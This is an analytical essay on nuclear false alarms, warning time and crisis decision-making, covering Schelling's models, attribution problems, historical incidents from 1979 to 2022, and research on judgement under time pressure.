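Like the basic game, the warning model leaves out time. Schelling admitted this in a footnote, saying that b should really be the chance of a false alarm per hour or per day, whereas the chance of missing an attack applies to each attack. This matters because a false alarm becomes more likely the longer a crisis lasts. If the chance is 1 percent a day, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 26 percent.

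In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used false-alarm records from NORAD, the American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, to estimate the risk of launching on warning. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted this policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate depends on the policy, since a government willing to wait could have the same alarm and not launch. But they thought there was evidence that both governments expected to be forced to adopt the policy in a serious crisis.

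The time available to check a single alarm also matters. Suppose that a crisis has a 16 percent chance of a false alarm, and that every two minutes of checking exposes half of the remaining false alarms without leading anyone to dismiss a real attack. Under these assumptions, the value of r is the same in every row of this table, which extends Schelling's model with invented figures.

| Minutes available for checking | Chance of attacking on a false alarm (b) |
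|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 0 | 16% |

A government that loses four of its six minutes has to accept four times as many mistaken attacks of its own to catch the same share of real enemy attacks. It could keep b at 2 percent by demanding stronger evidence before taking an alarm seriously, but then it would miss more enemy attacks. Less time therefore worsens the trade-off between mistaken attacks and missed ones. If staff can do six minutes' worth of checking in two, however, b stays at 2 percent.

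An analyst also has to choose when to warn. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who revises an estimate of the danger as evidence arrives. An early warning may be false, but waiting for certainty may leave too little time to carry out the response plan. If the plan takes longer to carry out, the analyst has to warn on weaker evidence.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He argued that leaders could wait for better evidence if nobody gained by striking an hour sooner or lost by striking an hour later. When speed is critical, a leader who receives a false alarm is under intense pressure to act on it, and each side also has to assume that the other is under the same pressure.

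Schelling distinguished forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. The United States was debating whether to keep some of its bombers in the air at all times, and critics alleged that this would cause more accidents than keeping them ready on the ground. Schelling accepted this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that bombers already in the air would survive an attack on their bases, so leaders would have less need to act on a doubtful warning. The Soviet Union, knowing this, could be calmer too. A government that relies on warning to save its missiles remains under pressure to act even when the warning is doubtful.

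### How much should one alarm count?

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that:

- the chance of an attack during a given watch is 1 in 10,000;
- the system detects 99 percent of attacks;
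- when there is no attack, it raises a false alarm in 1 watch out of 1,000.

Over ten million watches there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real, so when a crew hears one, the chance of an attack is about 9 percent.

A second system with the same accuracy would help distinguish attacks from false alarms if its errors were independent of the first system's. Both would go off in about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but in only about 10 of the peaceful watches. The chance of an attack is therefore 99 percent if both systems go off, and about 1 in 1,000 if only the first does.

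Two warning systems may share a faulty computer, or the same unusual sunlight may trigger false alarms in both. A second system's value as a check therefore depends on how often it also goes off when the first raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the second system repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance of a real attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
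| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

In the last row, the second alarm adds nothing. Even a fairly small overlap in errors removes most of the second alarm's value. If the second system repeats one in ten of the first one's errors, an attack reported by both is no more likely to be real than false. Crews may not be able to tell how large the overlap is, because it comes from faults that nobody has found yet.

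The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The American research organisation RAND notes that analysts generally assume the risk of nuclear use, accidental or otherwise, is higher during a conflict. If leaders in a crisis think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single alarm from the same equipment implies a 91 percent chance of attack. They might be right to take it that seriously, but Schelling thought that false alarms are also more likely when forces are on extraordinary alert. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold in the crisis, the chance of attack after an alarm falls to 50 percent.

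There is a case for requiring a second, independent source to confirm a warning of attack during a crisis, but American procedure seems to require only one. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's study of inadvertent nuclear war says that during a crisis between the United States and Russia, a positive indication from a single sensor system is enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack is under way. The loss of a sensor "to presumed hostile action" also counts as a positive indication. This makes some sense, since an attacker might begin by destroying sensors. But it means that an ordinary breakdown, if blamed on the enemy, can count as evidence of a missile attack.

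### When leaders aren't sure who attacked

Schelling ended his chapter with two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each is tempted to shoot on sight, and both would be safer if they could agree to wait a little longer before shooting. But the figure in the dark could also be a burglar, so neither would want to wait too long. States face the same problem when they know that something has happened but not who did it.

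Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one of several possible attackers gets a chance to attack a defender, who then sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. The defender can make Schelling's two mistakes, and it can also blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department found intruders in its computer networks and at first attributed the intrusion to Iraq. The trail led through Abu Dhabi, and the Americans sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

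In the model, one aggressive state makes all the others more dangerous. If it attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so they can attack with less fear of retaliation. They may even try to make their attacks look like its work. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, attackers are more likely to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

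Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model because it makes each alarm more convincing, so a real attacker is less likely to go unpunished. In Schelling's account, by contrast, false alarms are dangerous because they can start a war. Detecting more attacks also strengthens deterrence if the defender can tell who made them.

Some improvements to warning systems backfire, much like Schelling's perverse innovations. Suppose the United States faces North Korea as its only possible attacker. The alarm sounds in three-quarters of cases when North Korea attacks and in a quarter of cases when it doesn't. The United States will retaliate only if it is at least 50 percent sure that an attack has occurred, and North Korea values a successful attack at one-third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, which makes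 an alarm 50 percent likely to be real, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of the attacks, and when they do, they are certain North Korea is responsible. But an alarm without the code now looks more likely to be false than it did before, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate after such an alarm. North Korea takes advantage of this, and the chance that it attacks rises from a quarter to a third. If attacks do enough damage, the United States is worse off than before, even though its information is strictly better.

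Better detection can also encourage attacks if it makes attackers harder to tell apart. In another of the paper's examples, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough of the attacker to retaliate when an attack looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Iran then becomes unsure who is behind attacks that look Israeli as well. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

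These results depend on attackers knowing, at least roughly, how good the defender's information is. A secret improvement could only help. The model also leaves out the fear central to Schelling's, because the defender is deciding whom to punish and doesn't lose its forces by waiting. Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does best if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. After at least some signals, that policy calls for more retaliation than the defender would otherwise choose in the moment, but it may call for less when the evidence about who attacked is especially ambiguous. A state that has to launch its missiles before they are destroyed may not be able to follow such a policy, because it has to act while the evidence is still ambiguous.

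## How many minutes do leaders have, and what happened in past false alarms?

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Leaders who want to launch their own missiles before an attack destroys them have only part of this time to decide. Their officers first have to detect the attack, judge whether it is real and reach them, and the missile crews need time to carry out any order.

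### From launch to impact

After investigating a run of false alarms, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so they are less likely to share an error.

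For a land-based missile the sequence runs roughly like this:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missile leaves its silo. |
| 1–2 | A satellite detects the exhaust. |
| Next few minutes | Duty officers at four command posts hold a *missile display conference*. If the threat looks possible, a *threat assessment conference* brings in senior officers, and bomber crews may start their engines. |
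| After that | If the threat persists, a *missile attack conference* brings in the president. |
| About 15 | Radars in the far north detect the missile. |
| About 30 | The warhead lands. |

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, puts the warning time at about 15 minutes from the northern radars and 25 to 30 minutes from satellites. A president who insists on radar confirmation therefore gives up half the missiles' flight time. This may help explain why American procedure in a crisis accepts a warning from a single sensor system, as the previous section described.

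*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes what happens if the president decides to retaliate. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from a set of prepared options. The Pentagon's command post turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch.

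The time left for the decision itself is:

**decision time = warning time − detection − assessment − communication − execution**

Warning time here means the time from launch to impact. The example below allows six minutes for assessment, about what American officers needed during a false alarm in 1979. The figures for detection, communication and execution are assumptions.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
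|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 30 | 10 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 6 |
| Communication | 5 | 5 |
| Execution | 10 | 10 |
| **Decision time** | **7** | **−13** |

Robert Gates, a White House official in 1979 and later defense secretary, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. Some steps can overlap, which would leave a little more time. The negative figure means the submarine's missile would land before a launch order could take effect, even if the leader decided instantly. An attacker could use submarines to hit the capital and command posts first, so the leader's deadline may come well before the land-based missiles would arrive.

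### Who needs the minutes?

Leaders have this little time only if their government relies on launch under attack, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. (Hays calls this launch on tactical warning, and uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first explosions.) The policy suits missiles in fixed silos, which an accurate attack could destroy. But nobody can recall the missiles if the warning turns out to be false.

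Bomber crews also have only minutes to escape, but unlike missiles, bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and come back if it proves false. Submarines hidden at sea don't have to react to a warning to survive, so a leader with enough of them can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

Retaliation also requires a surviving leader or someone else who can give the order. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this reason. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if nuclear weapons were exploding and they had lost contact with the leadership. Perimeter gave those few officers a great deal of power, but it also gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a warning alone.

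The American government doesn't reveal whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack. Hays reports that the government's plans include elements of all three and that it considers the ambiguity a deterrent. The drawback is that a cautious adversary has to assume the Americans might launch on warning.

### Shorter distances and faster missiles

Neighbouring states have much less time. If we ignore air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile on the lowest-energy arc takes about √(2d/g) seconds to travel a distance d, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Islamabad is roughly 700 kilometres from Delhi, which gives a flight time of a little over six minutes. The engine burn might add another minute. Even if officers in either country could halve every staff time in the table, they would not finish before the missile landed.

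SIPRI notes that proximity shortens missile flights, which increases the pressure to respond to a perceived attack. But it may also make a state hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour, because the fallout could drift back over the border. Neither India nor Pakistan can sensibly count on launching under attack, so each is safer with forces that can survive an attack. Leaders who don't trust their forces to survive can't solve the problem by reacting quickly. They would have to strike before the other side launched anything, which is the temptation in Schelling's model.

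Over long distances, hypersonic glide vehicles do not necessarily arrive sooner than the warheads of ordinary long-range missiles. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and those warheads already fly much faster than that. The newer glide vehicles launch on a rocket, then glide through the upper atmosphere, where drag slows them.

Gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads, so the curve of the Earth hides them from ground radars for longer. A radar at sea level can detect an object at height h from about √(2rh) away, where r is the Earth's radius. That is about 3,600 kilometres for a warhead 1,000 kilometres up, but only about 800 for a glider at 50 kilometres, a distance the glider might cover in under three minutes. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so leaders would know something was coming. But radar confirmation would arrive very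 late, and officers would be less sure of the target because a glider can turn.

A cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, can give less warning than a ballistic missile even if it is slower than an airliner. When it flies at a height of 50 metres, the horizon hides it from a radar at the target until it is about 25 kilometres away, less than two minutes before it arrives. It also lacks the large rocket plume that warning satellites are designed to detect.

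### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Operators had seen false warnings before, but none that so closely matched an attack meant to destroy American command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

Staff were using a simulated attack to test software on NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive considers a distortion.

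During the 1979 NORAD false alarm, a display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident in the official account given to President Carter (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). He wrote that officers at other command posts noticed anomalies within a minute because they received some sensor data directly. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. By Brown's account, officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

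The false alarm still nearly reached the president. Gates recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting some 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no attack.

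Accounts disagree about how far the military response went. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. But *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. The National Security Archive has also publicised evidence that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown's memo is a first-hand government record from the same month, but he was also reassuring the president about a system he was responsible for.

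### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command post received signs of a submarine attack.

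NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed 46-cent circuit was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display showing the outgoing messages.

Officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't match any pattern that an attack would produce, and each command post had different numbers. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the officers recognised the error within two or three minutes.

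The alert took longer to stop. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that the alarm was false.

Three days later, NORAD's engineers recreated the conditions to look for the fault and set off the alarm again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, installed a display of outgoing warnings, and moved software testing to a separate site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the site cost $16 million.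 Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

The command posts had handled the bad data well, but there was some confusion afterwards. Senators Hart and Goldwater also worried that the same crews might not have recognised a real attack that began with nonsensical data.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. The Soviet Union brought a new satellite system into service in 1983 to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system signaled a launch from the United States, and then four more.

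Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker responsible for checking such warnings, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. He later said he decided within about five minutes. His main reason, according to Forden and colleagues, was that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence would have been weak at first, since real missiles would not have come into range until about halfway through their flight.

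The explanation for the false alarm is a reconstruction. The Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. Forden and colleagues think high clouds there reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with a different view as a backup, which fits their explanation.

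Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". This depends on whether Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the Soviet system as built to do so. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. He maintains in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Several higher command centres also stood between Petrov and any decision. Petrov's judgement was brave and correct, but if Podvig is right, a wrong one would probably not have started a war by itself.

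### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had sent out a notice in December, but it never reached the Russian radar crews, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The rocket looked much like a Trident, an American submarine missile. Its early stages burned out below the radar's horizon. When it came into range, its spent third stage trailed it at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. It also dropped its nosecone at a height similar to a Trident's.

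Petrov's argument about numbers would have been less reassuring here, because even a single warhead could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack if it exploded high on the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. The rocket crossed that path, though it was heading away from Russia. Forden and colleagues think Russia's satellites resolved the alarm by showing that no land-based missiles had left the United States. The satellites could not rule out an attack by submarines, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes. Five years later, with most of the satellites out of service, Russia could watch the American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day.

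A day later Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said that the alarm had made him use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Federation of American Scientists says that the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness and that a decision came perhaps two minutes before the deadline. But a former Russian diplomat quoted by Russia Matters had heard that the alert never reached the missile crews. Podvig doubts that it even reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards, when Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he rates the danger at three out of ten. The Russian government has never released the details, so the evidence for the popular account, in which Yeltsin had minutes to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, is rather weak.

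### March 2022: a real missile

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Unlike the other cases, this one involved a real weapon crossing a border between nuclear-armed states. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for about seven minutes before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

Pakistan's officers had accurate data showing a single missile and where it was going, but they couldn't see what it carried or why it was coming. India could have told them, but it didn't publicly admit the mistake for two days. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan waited, and had little choice, because the missile landed before its leaders could have decided much.

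### Luck or safeguards?

The way the alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended reassured American officials. Brown told Carter there was no chance that anyone would do something irretrievable because of ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. Officials from the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, were less comfortable, recalling in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

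Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, and Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, doubt that good safeguards explain the outcome. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a complex system. He thinks officials blamed a chip and a tape to avoid questioning the design. He also argues that a false alarm could have gone worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. An overlap with a test was plausible, since a Soviet training launch from submarines had itself led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed.

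Blair argues that American planners weakened an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was happening or had already happened, when they adopted launch under attack as an option in the late 1970s. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, he credited the Soviet command system with safety features that often exceeded American standards.

The checks worked, and officers usually had good reasons for dismissing the alarms. But in 1979 and 1980 they relied largely on the same check, comparing NORAD's display with the sensors. That check works when the fault is in a computer downstream of the sensors, but it would have been much less useful in 1983, when the satellite system itself was at fault and Petrov had to rely partly on a guess about how Americans would start a war.

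We can learn little about how dangerous each false alarm was from the fact that none led to nuclear war. If each of the four alarms had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all four would be 96 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would still be 66 percent. Peace was likely in either case, so it hardly helps us choose between the two estimates. It does count against very high figures, since at 50 percent each the chance of escaping all four would be only 6 percent. Even that inference may be too strong, because if one of the alarms had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record.

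How far alarms escalated is more informative. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, American officers held 147 missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. This is evidence that the early stages filter out most errors in peacetime, but it provides little evidence about the last stage, which no alarm had reached.

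The filter may not work as well in a crisis, when officers have more reason to believe a warning. Postol (2015) notes that relations between Russia and the West were good during the 1995 alarm and thinks the same alarm would be more dangerous in a confrontation. The closest American test is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which also produced false warnings, some involving NORAD. These warnings remained virtually unknown for many years.

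## How does a shortage of time affect judgement in a crisis?

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American duty officers took two to six minutes to conclude, correctly, that no missiles were coming. This shows that people can judge some things well in very little time. But these officers were working in peacetime, and they could use other sensors to check whether an attack was under way. A head of government in a crisis also has to judge what a foreign leader intends, and sensors cannot detect intentions.

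### What counts as a crisis

The political scientist Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, complained that writers used the word "crisis" for any urgent problem. In his narrower definition, a crisis threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time before the chance to respond changes or disappears, and takes leaders by surprise. Hermann expected leaders to decide differently when all three features are present than when only one or two are. High-threat situations fall into four kinds, depending on whether time is short and whether leaders are surprised.

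| | Little time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | *Crisis*: a few top officials decide, with little information. Example: Korea, 1950. | *Innovative*: officials search for new options. Example: the Suez Canal dispute, 1956. |
| **Expected** | *Reflexive*: leaders carry out a plan they already have. Example: the Berlin blockade, 1948. | *Deliberative*: many agencies study the problem and bargain over it. Example: American rearmament, 1949–50. |

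"Little time" in these examples can mean days. President Truman first met his advisers about Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early on Friday. Leaders in that position can't collect much new information, so Hermann expected them to rely on loose analogies with past events and on what they already thought of the country responsible. He also expected them to overreact or underreact more often. He illustrated these hypotheses with American cases but did not test them in this essay.

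A missile warning seems closer to what Hermann called a reflexive situation than to a crisis. Governments have planned for such warnings for decades, and an American president would choose from prepared options. Hermann thought that leaders who knew they had already considered a problem might respond almost automatically, faster than in a true crisis. A plan therefore saves minutes, but the leader also relies on the planners' assumptions and has little chance to question them.

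### Misperception against the clock

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, to see other states as more hostile and more centrally controlled than they are, and to find it hard to believe that anyone could see their own state as a menace. He was describing judgement in general, not only judgement under time pressure, but there are good reasons to expect haste to make each error worse.

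A numerical example can show the effect on expectations. Suppose that two leaders each receive a false report of an attack. One trusts the supposed attacker and puts the chance that the attack is real at 10 percent, while the other is suspicious and puts it at 60 percent. Their officers can make a series of independent checks, each three times as likely to find nothing if there is no attack as if there is one, and every check they make finds nothing.

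| Checks completed | Trusting leader's estimate | Suspicious leader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 4% | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2% |

Both leaders can see that an attack is very unlikely if they have time for four checks, but if they have time for only one, their decisions depend mostly on what they already thought of the adversary. The table also assumes that both leaders read the evidence correctly. If Jervis is right, the more suspicious leader may dismiss a reassuring result, perhaps by deciding that the enemy has jammed the sensor.

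Leaders know about the quarrels and confusion in their own government, but they tend to treat whatever the other side does as part of a plan. It takes time to find out whether a foreign officer acted on orders, and a leader who can't wait may think it safer to assume that he did. On 1 August 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, asked the Cabinet for permission to call up the fleet's reserves. The Cabinet refused, and he called them up anyway. Any German who learned of this would naturally have taken it for a decision by the British government.

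The tsar made the third mistake a week earlier. His ministers had recommended mobilising four military districts and the Black Sea fleet in response to Austria's threats against Serbia. When he approved this, he added the words "and Baltic" by hand. No minister pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet would be a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet there was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser remembered Japan's surprise attack on the Russians at Port Arthur in 1904 and ordered his own ships home to Kiel. With another day to read the order, an adviser might have noticed the problem.

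Some evidence suggests that perceptions of hostility grew during the July crisis. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) compared British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. Writers exaggerated the other side's interest in power when reporting its statements, and played down their own side's. The gap widened as the crisis went on. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. But the two crises differed in many ways besides the time available, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the distortion came from haste.

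### What leaders wrote in July 1914

A Stanford group that included Ole Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody made the best-known attempt to measure the effects of time pressure. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) used published documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders marked passages in which leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions, and passages about the choices open to their own country, its allies and its enemies. Holsti reported a coder reliability of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

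Holsti divided the 1914 crisis into twelve periods, each with about the same volume of documents. He compared the periods up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August, when the war spread across Europe. The early periods lasted longer because leaders produced fewer documents per day. By the end, leaders had less time to read a growing number of documents.

As war approached in 1914, leaders wrote more about time. They also tended to describe their own actions as forced while believing that their enemies still had a choice. When the Kaiser learned of Russia's military preparations, he wrote, "Then I must mobilize too!" But he told the tsar that the tsar could still avert disaster. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought mediation could begin if Germany would only "press the button". The Kaiser thought Britain could calm the crisis at once by warning Russia and France that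 it would not help them.

Leaders may have had political reasons to claim that they had no choice. Holsti acknowledged this, but found much the same pattern in documents meant only for a government's inner circle. This suggests that leaders were not just posturing for the public, though officials can also make excuses to colleagues and themselves.

It is harder to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of approaching war. By the last week, foreign armies were already mobilising and some options had gone, so a calm and accurate observer would also have written more about time and necessity. Jervis discussed the Stanford studies in an essay on the drawbacks of quantification, and one obvious drawback is that counting statements does not show whether they were true. The study also covers a single crisis, chosen because it led to war. Holsti thought that social scientists might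 reject the hypotheses if the same pattern appeared in only one crisis in ten, but that this should not reassure anyone with nuclear weapons.

Holsti also cited an opposing view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who had argued in 1941 that governments decide on war by careful calculation, long before the fighting starts. If Abel was right about 1914, the hurried messages of the last week would have resulted from decisions already made. His claim that this happens "in every case" seems too strong, given how often the Kaiser changed his mind; on 28 July, for example, the Kaiser wrote that every reason for war had disappeared.

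Leaders had several weeks in 1914 that they hardly used. Early in the crisis Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, doubted that Austria would do anything serious and expected the storm to "blow over". Leaders could have spent those weeks seeking a settlement, but only if they had known they would need one.

Gallhofer and Saris, in *Strategy Choices of Foreign Policy Decision Makers*, studied how Dutch officials compared their options at the start of the war by turning the arguments in government documents into decision trees. To describe the officials' choices, they had to develop a new rule based on what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without searching for the best one. Hurried officials might well do this, but so do people with plenty of time, so a comparison with Dutch decisions in calmer months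 would be more informative.

### What experiments can tell us

Experimenters, unlike historians, can set a deadline for one group and not for another. In laboratory studies, people choosing under time pressure typically begin by working faster. If that isn't enough, they look at less of the information and use simpler rules. Presidents probably also look at less information when they have less time. But the participants in these studies are usually students making low-stakes choices, so the size of the effect in a laboratory is a very poor guide to its size in the White House.

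The best-known experiments on nuclear choices vary the number of deaths, not the time available to decide. Scientific American describes a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that asked members of the American public about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved of the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and support fell only to about 48 percent when it would kill two million.

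*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that support for a strike also depends on what people compare it with. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may accept it as a "lesser evil" if the alternative is an attack that would kill millions. This could matter a great deal when time is short. If an adviser presents a nuclear strike as the only alternative to a much worse attack, a leader with a few minutes to decide has little chance to ask whether there is a third option. But this effect of time pressure is an inference from experiments on framing, and it would be better to test it directly with serving officials under a deadline.

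Heads of government differ from survey respondents in ways that could help or hurt their judgement. They have advisers, experience and a much stronger reason to think carefully, but they have probably spent far less time rehearsing a nuclear alert than the officers who brief them. McDermott (2026) argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to let their psychology influence decisions, and lists overconfidence among the biases they are prone to. She expects AI and hypersonic missiles to increase the time pressure.

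### Anger, fear and losing control

Brinkmanship is usually described as a contest in which leaders let events slip partly out of their hands. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott object that somebody still has to decide to start a nuclear war. They think much of the danger comes from the fact that leaders can't reliably predict their own reactions, let alone their opponent's. They describe three sources of risk:

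- **Accidents.** A plane strays or a weapon misfires, and a leader has to decide how to respond.
- **Self-control.** A leader panics, acts in anger or misreads the enemy.
- **Control of others.** A subordinate acts without permission, or the adversary makes the next choice.

A leader with a few hours to decide can investigate an accident, calm down or countermand a subordinate's order. A leader with a few minutes has to rely more on fast, intuitive thinking, which Pauly and McDermott say depends heavily on emotion. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a specialist on technology and security, argued in a 2020 book chapter that such thinking may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons, though they accept that it serves people well in most of life, where the stakes are lower.

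The effect of emotion on a first strike is hard to predict. Pauly and McDermott report that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and more cautious. In Schelling's game, a pessimistic leader would overestimate the chance of being attacked and might strike first as a result. But a cautious leader might be reluctant to start a nuclear war. When waiting and attacking could both be fatal, it isn't obvious which a frightened leader will think is safer.

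Pauly and McDermott support their argument with psychological research and historical examples, which give us reason to expect worse decisions when leaders have less time. They do not measure how much a leader's choices change when the time available falls from an hour to ten minutes.

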